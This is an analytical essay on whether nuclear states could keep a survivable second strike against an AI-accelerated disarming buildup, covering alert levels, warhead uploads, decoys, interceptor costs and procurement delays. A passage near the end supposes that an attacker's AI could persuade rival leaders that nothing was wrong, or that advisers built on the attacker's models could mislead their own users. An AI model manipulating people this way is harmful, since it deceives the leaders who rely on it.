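On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five missiles were coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile exhaust. They had been in regular service for about a year. A rival that rushed new warning sensors into service during a buildup would have just as little experience with their faults.

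Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree greatly reduces false alarms if their faults are independent. If satellites and radars each raised one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes, the two would overlap about once every 26,000 years. That calculation leaves out faults elsewhere in the warning system, such as the one in the data display system that caused the 1979 alarm. Officers recognized that alarm as false because they had time to check it.

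A buildup also makes a false alarm more believable. A warning system might produce one convincing false alarm every ten years on average and always detect a real attack. If leaders think the chance of an attack is 1% a year, that implies a convincing alarm has about a 9% chance of being real. If a rival's buildup raises their estimate to 10% a year, the chance that the alarm is real rises to 50%. They would be more likely to launch even though the sensors had not changed.

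### How long a force can stay on alert

Dispersal and higher alert may be hard to sustain through a disarming buildup, which would last years, whereas a crisis may last only weeks. Submarines are the clearest example. If each one needs a day in port for every day at sea, a fleet of 12 can keep six at sea indefinitely. It could send out ten for a few months, but most would then need maintenance at about the same time, leaving few at sea. An attacker could wait until then to strike.

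Britain always keeps one of its four missile submarines at sea. Some recent patrols have lasted more than six months, partly because other submarines were stuck in maintenance. Long patrols wear out equipment and make it harder to keep trained crews.

The United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock during the 1960s. It stopped these flights in 1968, after bomber crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered radioactive material. But it kept other armed bombers on the ground, ready to take off within minutes, until 1991. A rich state can evidently sustain a fairly high alert for decades if it rotates its forces and avoids the most dangerous practices.

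Rotation would protect mobile launchers too. A state with 100 launchers could keep 33 in the field at any time, so a surprise attack would have to find 33 moving targets. If the attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, it would have only an 18% chance of destroying them all. But on average fewer than two would survive, and a large missile shield might stop their missiles. If the chance of destroying each launcher fell to 80%, an average of six or seven would survive.

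### An attack before anyone is on alert

Pimpale argues against relying on these measures because a surprise attack in peacetime would come before a rival had taken most of them, and perhaps too quickly for launch on warning.

The usual reply is that a rival would abandon its peacetime routines if it saw a buildup. Thousands of interceptors entering orbit would give it strong reason to send out more submarines and keep some launchers in the field. Pimpale accepts that a high alert makes a disarming attack much harder and that a defender can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly.

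So far there is little sign of such a change in China. In January 2026, a year after Trump ordered Golden Dome, China still appeared to keep nearly all its warheads in storage. That does not show China would stay passive, since the orbital interceptors were still years away and it could raise its alert level much sooner. A better test would be how China responded once the attacker's weapons began to enter service in large numbers.

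A rival can reasonably wait until then, but not until the last signs of an attack. In 1983 American officials took about a week to notice that Soviet aircraft in East Germany had gone on alert, which is longer than an attacker would need to strike launchers still in their garrisons. A rival would therefore have to raise its alert level on the evidence of the buildup itself. If the attacker's main gain came from software, there might be no visible buildup for the rival to respond to.

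## Answers that take months to years: more warheads, more launchers and harder shelters

Dispersal and higher alert protect only the weapons a rival already has. Given months or years, the rival can also build more of them, and some past expansions were very fast:

| Buildup | Period | Added | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Minuteman missiles in silos | October 1962 – April 1967 | 1,000 | 220 |
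| US missile submarines | December 1959 – April 1967 | 41 | 5 or 6 |
| Soviet intercontinental missile launchers | October 1966 – mid-1970 | About 1,030 | 280 |
| Soviet Yankee-class submarines | 1967–74 | 34 | About 5 |
| Chinese silos | March 2020 – early 2026 | About 350, not all finished | 60 |
| Chinese DF-26 launchers | 2018–25 | About 280 | 40 |

The American averages begin when the first weapons entered service, so they leave out development time. The Air Force started work on the Minuteman in 1958, four years before the first missiles went on alert.

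China has dug silos at roughly a quarter of the Minuteman pace, and it has had trouble filling them. According to Pentagon figures cited by Kristensen and colleagues, China has 550 intercontinental missile launchers but only 400 missiles. The empty silos can serve as decoys while China expands its factories to catch up. CNN found that sites connected with missile production and the rocket force had grown by 21 million square feet, or about two square kilometres, since early 2020.

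China's warhead numbers have grown less steadily. The Pentagon's counts passed 400, 500 and 600 in successive years from 2022 to 2024. But Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that China added only about 20 warheads during 2025, bringing its total from 600 to 620. To reach the 1,000 that the Pentagon still expects by 2030, China would have to add 75 to 95 a year.

A shortage of plutonium could stop the growth soon after that. China has about 2.9 tonnes available for weapons, which Kristensen and colleagues think is enough for roughly 1,000 warheads. By some estimates, two new reactors at Xiapu could produce another 330 kilograms a year, enough for about 80 warheads at 4 kilograms each. But the first reactor began running at low power in mid-2023 and was probably still in testing in early 2025, and China says both are for civilian use. Faster factories would help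 only partly, because fuel has to spend time in a reactor and then cool before anyone can extract the plutonium.

### Uploading stored warheads

The United States and Russia can expand much sooner, because both keep warheads in storage and have missiles with room for them. Placing those warheads on the missiles is called upload. New START, the treaty that expired in February 2026, had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimates how far each side could now go:

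| Where the warheads go | US warheads, now and at most | Russian warheads, now and at most | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 → 780 | 200 → 586 | Weeks |
| Submarines | 970 → 1,920 | 640 → 992 | Months (about six for the US) |
| Land-based missiles | 400 → 800 | 878 → 1,254 | Years |

Adding warheads to submarine missiles takes months because each submarine has to return to port in turn. Adding them to land-based missiles takes longest because crews must visit every silo, and the United States is short of people and facilities for the work.

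The real increases would probably be smaller. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States would realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarine missiles, about half the maximum, because planners want to keep some missiles lightly loaded for limited strikes. Russia may also have fewer spare warheads than Knox assumes. Kristensen and colleagues count about 810 strategic warheads in Russian storage in their latest estimate, enough to raise the deployed force by 45%, although they also repeat an earlier estimate of up to 60%.

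Neither Russia nor the United States had announced a large upload by spring 2026. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits for the time being, and the United States turned down an offer for both countries to do so. The US Air Force says it could add warheads to its Minuteman missiles if ordered, and restore nuclear weapons to the 30 of its 76 B-52 bombers that can no longer carry them, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

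Upload is a poor defence against a disarming strike, because putting more warheads in the same silos, ports and airfields gives the attacker no new targets to hit. Knox also warns that fuller silos make a first strike more tempting. Upload helps more at sea, where a full upload would raise the average American submarine's load from about 69 warheads to 137, all available for retaliation if the submarine survived. The attacker would still need no more orbital interceptors, because these hit missiles before they release their warheads, but its ground-based defences would face more warheads from each missile that got through.

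The attacker gains more from upload. Adding 950 warheads to American submarines would let the United States aim two at each of 475 silos, more than China has built in six years. Even the more realistic upload would cover 200 to 250 silos.

That advantage lasts only until the reserves are used up, because new American warheads would then need new plutonium cores, called pits. In 2015 Congress told the government to be able to make 80 pits a year by 2030, and Knox reports that the government has no hope of meeting that date. Even 80 new warheads a year, at two per silo, would cover only 40 new silos, and China has averaged 60 a year. The United States could delay the shortage by reusing some of its nearly 1,500 retired warheads, and AI might speed up pit production. Otherwise, digging silos is a weak answer for the first few years but becomes more effective after that.

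### France and Britain

On 2 March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in French warheads and said France would stop publishing the total (Flatoff, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026). The increase is the first since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026). France now has about 290 warheads. One of Macron's reasons was that France's competitors are improving their defences, Forces News (2026) reported, so the decision is partly a response to missile defence, though he did not say whose.

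France could build more warheads from the plutonium and highly enriched uranium it already has. International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials* (2026) estimates that 300 French warheads contain about 1.2 of France's 6 tonnes of plutonium and 5 of its 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. On those figures, the stock is enough for about 1,500 warheads in total. France does need fresh tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion, because tritium decays within years. It plans to make some in a power station at Civaux.

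Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021. Kristensen and Korda saw no sign that the stockpile had grown in 2025, though they expect it to. Britain also plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs, for a mission starting in the early 2030s. Britain and France each rely mainly on four submarines, and extra warheads do not increase the number of submarines an attacker has to find.

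### Tunnels, concrete and new submarines

Tunnels are among the faster things to build. At China's Hami silo field, where work began in March 2021, an underground complex with three entrances was complete by late 2022 and another with five entrances by the end of 2023. Digging at the Yumen field started in early 2025, and a year later the complex there had two entrances but was far from finished. Kristensen and colleagues think the complexes could store warheads, which would let crews arm the nearby missiles sooner in a crisis.

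A deep tunnel can protect launchers or warheads from almost any explosion above it, but they have to come out to be used. An attacker that knows where the entrances are can try to collapse them, so adding entrances, including some the attacker has not found, helps more than digging deeper.

Thicker silos offer less protection against an accurate attacker. Close to a nuclear explosion, peak pressure falls roughly with the cube of distance, so a silo eight times as strong can survive an explosion half as far away. Suppose half of the attacker's warheads land close enough to destroy the original silo. Against the stronger one, only about 16% would:

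1 − 0.5^(1/4) = 0.16

The attacker could get back to 50% by halving its typical miss distance. Much of that improvement could come from software, while the defender would have to rebuild every silo. Hardening also can't protect a silo that ends up inside the crater.

Submarines are the most valuable addition and by far the slowest. The United States got its first missile submarine quickly by adding a missile section to an attack submarine it was already building, then produced 40 more in a little over seven years, a pace no country matches now. Britain began its first Dreadnought-class submarine in 2016, hoping to have it in service by 2028, and now expects it in the early 2030s. The first American Columbia is 17 months late and will not go on patrol before 2031. China's next class also appears to be behind schedule, so China is building more of its existing one. That is probably the right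 choice for a state in a hurry, even if the older design is noisier.

### How states answered earlier missile defences

When the Soviet Union began building missile defences around Moscow in the 1960s, the United States responded by fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. It tested the idea in 1968 and had the first three-warhead Minuteman missiles in service in 1970. Britain could not afford a new missile, so it added decoys to its existing ones under a secret programme called Chevaline. The system entered service only in 1982 and cost about £1 billion, several times the original estimate. Decoys can be expensive to develop even if they are cheap to make, because they have to look like warheads to sensors their designers have never examined.

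President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a nationwide missile shield, in 1983. Soviet scientists argued that copying it would waste money and that cheaper countermeasures could defeat it. Mikhail Gorbachev publicly took the same position and promised an "asymmetric" response. Soviet engineers worked on missiles that would be harder to intercept and on a glide vehicle that could steer around defences. Topol-M, a missile designed with countermeasures to missile defence, entered service in 1997, several years after the American plan and the Soviet Union had ended.

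Russia returned to the subject after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2018 President Putin presented a set of new weapons as the answer. Their progress since then has been mixed:

| Weapon | How it is meant to get past defences | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | Glides and manoeuvres after its rocket burns out | In service since 2019; Russia says two regiments have it |
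| Sarmat | A very large missile with many warheads | Due in 2018; successful test in May 2026, the first known since 2022 |
| Burevestnik | A nuclear-powered cruise missile that can take any route | Flew a claimed 14,000 kilometres in October 2025; probably years from service |
| Poseidon | A nuclear-powered torpedo | Russia claimed a test in October 2025; the submarine built to carry it took a decade |

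Burevestnik and Poseidon would avoid a shield against ballistic missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the same objection to missile defence in general, since a desperate state could also use stealth bombers or smuggle weapons in. The objection is sound, but an attacker could also try to destroy these weapons before launch. Poseidon's new submarine, the Khabarovsk, would add one submarine to those the attacker has to find. Burevestnik averaged about 930 kilometres an hour in its October test, roughly the speed of an airliner, so fighter aircraft could catch it if they knew where to look.

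Seventeen years passed between the American withdrawal from the treaty and Avangard's entry into service. Russia would probably move faster in an emergency. It was short of money for much of that period, and the American defences it feared never grew beyond a few dozen interceptors. The Soviet Union built more than a thousand missile launchers in under four years when it made them a priority, though unlike Avangard, these were copies of designs it already had.

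### What 100 extra missiles would cost each side

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, set a test for missile defence. Expanding the defence had to cost less than adding the missiles needed to beat it. In Pimpale's example of a $1 million missile, a defence using $10 million interceptors fails the test, but one using $100,000 interceptors appears to pass easily.

That comparison matches one interceptor with one missile. A fuller version is

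attacker's cost = missiles added × share that survive the first strike × shots at each × interceptor price ÷ share of interceptors in position

Suppose the defender adds 100 missiles for $100 million, and the attacker wants two shots at each. Ground-based interceptors might all be in position, but Lair and colleagues' model of an attack from a Chinese silo field implies that only about one in 250 orbiting interceptors would be. The last column assumes that the first strike destroys 90 of the 100 missiles before launch.

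| Price of an interceptor | All in position | One in 250 in position | One in 250 in position, ten missiles survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 billion | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| $1 million | $200 million | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| $100,000 | $20 million | $5 billion | $500 million |

So the reversal holds for ground-based interceptors but not for orbital ones. Even if each orbital interceptor cost $100,000 and the first strike were very successful, the attacker would spend five times as much as the defender, not counting launch costs. To break even, it would need interceptors that cost $20,000 each.

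The one-in-250 figure applies only when the missiles leave the same area together. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that launching this way is the easiest way to overwhelm orbital interceptors. But missiles packed into a silo field are also the easiest to destroy on the ground. If the missiles that survived were scattered across the world, the attacker could stop them with fewer interceptors.

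The result also depends on what the defender can buy for $1 million. A real intercontinental missile costs tens of millions. Even if each missile cost only $1 million, putting them in silos at Pimpale's price of $21 million each would bring the defender's total to $2.2 billion. The attacker would spend $500 million, although it would also need about 200 more warheads to attack the silos. This supports Pimpale's warning that a state behind in AI could pay more for each new silo than the attacker pays to defeat it. The defender would do better to spend the money on trucks and decoys.

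### Cheap decoys

Decoys work best against ground-based interceptors, which meet the warheads in space after the missile has released everything it carries. If interceptors cost $100,000 each and the attacker fires two at each object, it spends $200,000 per object. A $1 million missile therefore costs less than the interceptors fired at it if it releases more than five objects that the attacker cannot tell apart. Intercepting three warheads and ten good decoys would cost the attacker $2.6 million.

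If the attacker's sensors could reject nine of the ten decoys, it would have four objects left to shoot at. This would cost it $800,000, slightly less than the missile costs. Pimpale proposes pushing light decoys aside with lasers to achieve something similar. The defender could respond with heavier decoys, but these would leave less room for warheads.

A successful first strike also changes these numbers. If only one added missile in ten survived, the defender would need more than 50 convincing objects per missile to come out ahead on cost, not counting what the attacker spent on the strike. Chevaline suggests this many good decoys would be hard to produce. A few dozen balloons fit easily on a missile, but making every one behave like a warhead is much harder. Decoys on the ground have a similar advantage with fewer constraints, since a fake launcher can be as heavy as a real one.

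### A defender with AI of its own

Pimpale's reversal also assumes that the defender's costs stay where they are. If AI divides the attacker's costs by a and the defender's by d, an interceptor that began at ten times the price of a missile now costs

10 × d ÷ a

times as much. The attacker gets ahead, one interceptor against one missile, only if its costs fall by more than ten times as much as the defender's. With a tenfold cut for the attacker and a twofold cut for the defender, interceptors would still cost twice as much as missiles. If both sides cut costs tenfold, nothing would change.

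A gap that wide would be hard to open against China and harder to keep open for years, but it would be easier to open against Russia. Pimpale assumes that Russia would rely on openly available models several years behind the best. That lag looks too long at present, because in late 2026 the best open models trailed the leaders by months. But Russia would also need enough computers to run many copies of them, and engineers and factories able to use the designs.

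A rich attacker can win an arms race even if it has to spend more than the defender. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, so the United States could spend five dollars for every Russian dollar and still use a smaller share of its economy. Pimpale accepts that expanding the defender's arsenal would work in the short term, because the attacker would have to keep building until it was confident of dealing with the additions. Russia would do best with additions that cost the attacker far more than five times as much to counter as they cost Russia to build, such as decoy trucks, and worst with silos.

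## Whether rivals could finish their answer before the buildup was finished

Before a countermeasure can protect a rival, its government has to notice the buildup, agree on what it means, and order and pay for a response. In the United States, the last step alone takes just over 12 years on average, measured from the start of a major weapons programme to its first usable units, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The 43 programmes that had delivered usable units took an average of 11 years, and 17 that had not are expected to take an average of about 12.4 years. Another six have no new delivery date yet, so the overall average will probably rise.

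Rivals would have to fund their answer before they could build it. Robert Hale and Ellen Lord, who led a commission on reforming the Pentagon's budget process, write in *The Final Recommendations and Report of the Commission* (2024) that preparing and passing a defence budget can take at least two years. If Congress is late and passes a stopgap budget, the Pentagon generally cannot start anything new. A state working at this pace might wait 14 years or more for the first few units of a completely new weapon.

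The Pentagon also has a faster route, intended to take no more than five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with several technologies that were not ready, and GAO found that some programmes ended without producing anything troops could use. The faster route works best for technology that already exists, so it suits a defender adding decoys, tunnels or more of its current missiles better than an attacker that still needs a way to track submarines across an ocean.

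Programmes can also fail. The US Army spent more than seven years on the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, before cancelling it. The Air Force spent over 13 years and $7 billion on a control system for GPS satellites before its head of acquisition recommended cancelling it. A rival that chose the wrong answer would have to start again with less time left.

The US military services began rewriting their rules in 2025. On 3 December 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* judged the plans incomplete, partly because the services were reluctant to give managers full power to make trade-offs.

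These are American delays, so they would slow the United States whether it was attacking or defending. China and Russia have fewer people to persuade. Hale and Lord say that both can move money more easily and that China funds its priorities steadily for years, though they also mention corruption, weak oversight and technical limits. Even so, China started work on its new silo fields about four years after the date Zhang gives for its decision on the scale of its new nuclear force.

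### Sputnik and the first Polaris patrol

A frightened government can move much faster. The US Navy officially began the programme for Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, in December 1956. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* says the original plan was to have the first missiles in service in 1963 and the full capability by 1965. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Pentagon brought the 1963 date forward to October 1960. The first submarine armed with Polaris left on patrol on 15 November 1960, about three years after Sputnik.

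The crash effort saved two or three years, measured against the 1963 date. The laboratory says five years, but it is comparing the first submarine with the scheduled date for the full capability.

Some of the groundwork was in place before Sputnik. In November 1955 the Navy set up a separate office for the missile, outside the bureaus that normally bought its weapons, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds its ships. The Navy also took shortcuts. It settled for a first version with a range of 1,200 miles while it developed a better one, and it added 130 feet to an attack submarine it was already building, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet.

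The Navy also sent Polaris to sea before testing the whole system, and no submarine fired one with a live warhead until May 1962, 18 months after the first patrol. A defender can take that risk because a missile that will probably work is still a deterrent, but an attacker that needs nearly everything to work the first time cannot.

Three years is still too short an estimate for a full reaction, because the United States had already chosen its response when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and only had to speed it up.

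### The attacker's own delays

The attacker's bureaucracy also takes time, because its interceptors, satellites and undersea vehicles need budgets, tests and trained crews. GAO's 12-year average covers only the first few units, and a disarming attack needs far more. Strong political backing helps secure funding, as Golden Dome shows, but that programme still plans to spend five years on development before it buys interceptors.

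Leaders would also have to approve the attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, or might believe it but still not be sure enough to order an attack that nobody could test first. Winter-Levy added that the United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to stop it from catching up, partly because American leaders thought the public would not accept such an attack.

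This hesitation comes after the weapons are ready, so it gives the defender extra time. If a window of vulnerability lasted six months and the attacker's leaders took a year to trust their own system, the window would close before they acted. They could still make threats in the meantime, so even a short window could harm the defender.

### Four worked cases

Counting from the attacker's decision to build, a window of vulnerability opens if

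build time < detection + interpretation + decision + response

and it lasts for

detection + interpretation + decision + response − build time

The inputs in this table are illustrations, in years. They are not forecasts.

| | Ordinary industry | AI-accelerated buildup, slow answer | AI-accelerated buildup, quick answer | Software gain, never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build time | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
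| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| Interpretation | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | – |
| Decision | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | – |
| Response | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | – |
| Total reaction time | 9 | 9 | 2 | No limit |
| Window | None, with 1 year to spare | 6 years | None, with 1 year to spare | Open indefinitely |

A rival's slow response might be to build new launchers and tunnels, and its quick response might be to use decoys and netting and keep more submarines at sea. If the attacker builds at the pace of ordinary industry, the rival can finish even the slow response in time. If AI cuts the buildup to three years and the rival responds exactly as it would have to the slower buildup, the rival's forces are vulnerable for six years.

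A year saved at any step shortens the window by a year. Choosing a quick answer saves the most, 3.75 years, but the rival must also decide quickly to close the window completely. If it chooses a quick answer but still takes four years to interpret the evidence and decide, a window of 2.25 years remains. If it decides quickly but chooses the slow answer, the window is 2.75 years.

Detection matters most in the software case, because a rival that doesn't learn of the gain won't start the other steps of its response. The window then stays open until the attacker strikes or the rival changes its forces for some other reason. Crews that regularly change their routes and hiding places would get some protection even without knowing about the gain.

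Nobody, including the attacker, knows in advance how long the buildup will take. Suppose it is equally likely to take any time between three and five years, the range implied by Pimpale's estimate for missile defence. A rival that finishes its answer within three years of the buildup's start is then safe, but if it takes four years, there is a 50% chance that the buildup will finish first. Each further month of delay adds about four percentage points to that risk.

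### A target that grows during the buildup

The formula treats the build time as fixed, but an attacker has to deal with the arsenal that exists when the buildup ends. Suppose the attacker needs 100 units of hardware, makes them at a steady rate and expects to finish in three years. If, after two years, the rival begins adding enough targets to require another 20 units a year, the attacker finishes after four and a half years. If the new targets required hardware as fast as the attacker could make it, the attacker would never finish.

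Adding weapons at a steady rate is a good response to an attacker with ordinary industry, but it achieves much less if the attacker's output doubles every year. The attacker would still make its first 100 units in three years, but by then it would be producing so quickly that the extra targets would delay it by only about three months.

Answers that multiply the number of units the attacker needs hold up better. If good decoys raised that number from 100 to 1,000, an attacker doubling its output every year would need a little over six years instead of three. But if its software learned to recognise the decoys, it would regain most of that time at once, without building anything.

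### Whose adaptation is faster?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani frame the question in much the same way as the formula. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the danger depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how fast threatened states adapt. A defender can become vulnerable because AI advances very quickly or because its own politics and bureaucracy are slow. The danger could rise and fall from year to year as each side gains and loses ground.

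They expect the defender to keep up in most cases, since many of its countermeasures are cheap and do not need the best AI. The table supports this as long as the defender also decides quickly, but their case is weaker if they assume that it will. Winter-Levy thinks things "would have to go wrong" for a nuclear state not to pay close attention to the survival of its forces. But a state can pay attention and still respond slowly, as the Soviet navy did when it took many years to make its submarines quieter.

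Winter-Levy also argues that institutions would slow the attacker even if the technology changed overnight. That is true, but they would slow the defender too, so the argument favours the defender only if its response needs fewer new organisations and less training than the attack does. This is the case for driving launchers out of their garrisons more often, but not for designing a new submarine.

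Pimpale's claim is about repeated rounds. The defender finds a countermeasure, the attacker finds a way around it, and the side with better AI does its part faster. If the attacker takes time a to defeat each new protection and the defender takes time d to replace it, the force is vulnerable for this share of the time:

d ÷ (a + d)

If the attacker needs six months to make one part of the arsenal vulnerable and the defender needs two years to fix it, that part is vulnerable 80% of the time. But the attacker needs every part to be vulnerable at the same moment. If submarines, mobile launchers and silos each go through this cycle independently, all three are vulnerable together about 51% of the time (0.8³). If both sides are equally fast, this happens only 12.5% of the time.

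Iterating faster could matter a great deal, but Pimpale mostly describes a lead in research and design, and the attacker must also build and deploy what it designs. If each round took the attacker two years because it needed new satellites, while the defender needed three months to change its nets and routes, each force would be vulnerable only 11% of the time. Pimpale concedes that protecting the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than defending against retaliation. The attacker therefore needs a large enough advantage in AI to overcome that difference before it starts to pull ahead.

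Pimpale also suggests that the defender could slow the buildup by interfering with the leader's AI. Several kinds of theft and sabotage together might delay the leader by several months. That delay could decide a close race but would hardly affect a six-year window. The interference would also have to happen early, because slowing the leader's AI does little once the weapons exist. The harsher methods could start the war the defender wants to avoid.

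*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that past weapons did not overturn deterrence because each improvement was small and slow enough for rivals to respond. With much faster progress, a nuclear arsenal mainly buys time. A state with its own AI industry can use that time to make its forces harder to destroy, which makes the attacker less certain of success and buys the defender more time. A state without an AI industry gets through the first round of improvements but falls behind in later ones.

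Russia could quickly put up nets and send submarines to sea without advanced AI, so it might withstand a first buildup. It would have more trouble if the attacker kept finding ways around those measures and only new designs, which take longer, would help. According to the essay, the smaller nuclear powers would probably be in more danger because they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries.

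But the essay does not say how long the first round would protect Russia. It mainly predicts that Russia's economy would fall so far behind that the state might collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did. That could happen without a disarming attack, and a better second-strike capability would not prevent it.

Delaney is the most confident that a rival would notice in time. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely and thinks that progress spread over months to years would probably give China time to respond. Very fast progress might surprise China, and very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead.

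Even if a rival detected the buildup instantly, it would still need time to respond, leaving a five-year window in the table's slow case. Delaney's argument matters more for the defender if it means the response can start earlier. China can see American AI improving before the United States decides to build anything, and could begin its response then. A three-year head start would cut the six-year window to three years, and a six-year head start would close it.

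China might not use the head start. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. That leaves a considerable chance that Chinese leaders would watch the technology closely and still not prepare for what it could do.

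### How large the leads in AI are now

All four positions depend on how far ahead the attacker's AI is. The United States and China, the two strongest countries in AI, are currently months apart. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index describes an even closer race, in which the gap has "effectively closed" and the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026 the top American model was 2.7% ahead. Epoch AI, by contrast, finds that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States.

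Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI depend partly on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares results for Kimi-K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, Kimi-K3 beat one leading American model on 19 and another on 12. Moonshot chose those tests, so the results probably overstate the model's relative ability, but they do not suggest an American lead of several years.

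A seven-month lead in AI would be short compared with a buildup. If the lead stayed constant through a three-year buildup, China would spend the last 29 months with AI at least as good as the attacker had at the start. The lead would also give the attacker a limited advantage in production. If both economies double every year and are otherwise equal, a seven-month head start gives about 1.5 times the production and a 14-month one about 2.2 times, by the same arithmetic as Binder's example of a two-year head start.

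China has some of the advantages that matter most for building hardware. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and leads in energy infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, compared with $12.4 billion in China. An American attacker might therefore have better designs, while a Chinese attacker might have more factories to build them in.

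Russia's position is harder to measure. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If companies keep releasing them, a state with no AI industry of its own could use good models for planning and analysis, but it might hesitate to trust a rival's model with its nuclear forces.

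Today's gaps are a weak guide to gaps in the 2030s. Epoch AI's figures compare models that companies have released, and a government could keep a much better model secret. Pimpale expects leads to grow once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Delaney argues that the difference in capability matters more than the difference in dates. If progress became several times faster, a seven-month lead could represent as much improvement as a lead of several years does now.

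### AI on the defender's side

AI could speed up the defender's response as well as the attacker's buildup. It can already help analysts search images for new construction. It could also compare what they find with budgets, exercises and patents, and work out which forces would be in danger if the buildup continued.

AI would help governments less with the decision itself. It could draft a budget in a day, but the two years that Hale and Lord describe include arguments between officials and votes in Congress. In the table's slow case, detection, interpretation and decision take five years. If half of that time were analysis that AI could do ten times faster, the total would fall to two and three-quarter years. The rival would still face a window of three and three-quarter years with the slow answer, but with the quick answer it would finish in three years, the same time as the buildup.

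Leaders would also have to trust the AI's conclusions. A president might doubt an AI analysis that appeared to locate every Chinese missile, and Chinese leaders might doubt one that pointed to an American plan to disarm them. But the defender needs much less confidence to act, because a mistake would waste money on decoys, while an attacker that trusted a faulty system could lose cities.

An attacker with better AI might try to persuade the defender's leaders that nothing was wrong. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that such persuasion would work well on people without help, but less well on leaders with their own AI advisers, because the leaders would trust those advisers more and the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. This is plausible for China, but less reassuring for a state whose advisers run on models from the potential attacker.

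A government could save more time by making some decisions in advance. It could design and fund decoys now, store parts for more launchers, and agree on what evidence would lead it to send extra submarines to sea. Lalwani recommends a more modest first step, hiring people who understand both AI and nuclear policy, because experts in the two fields rarely talk to each other.
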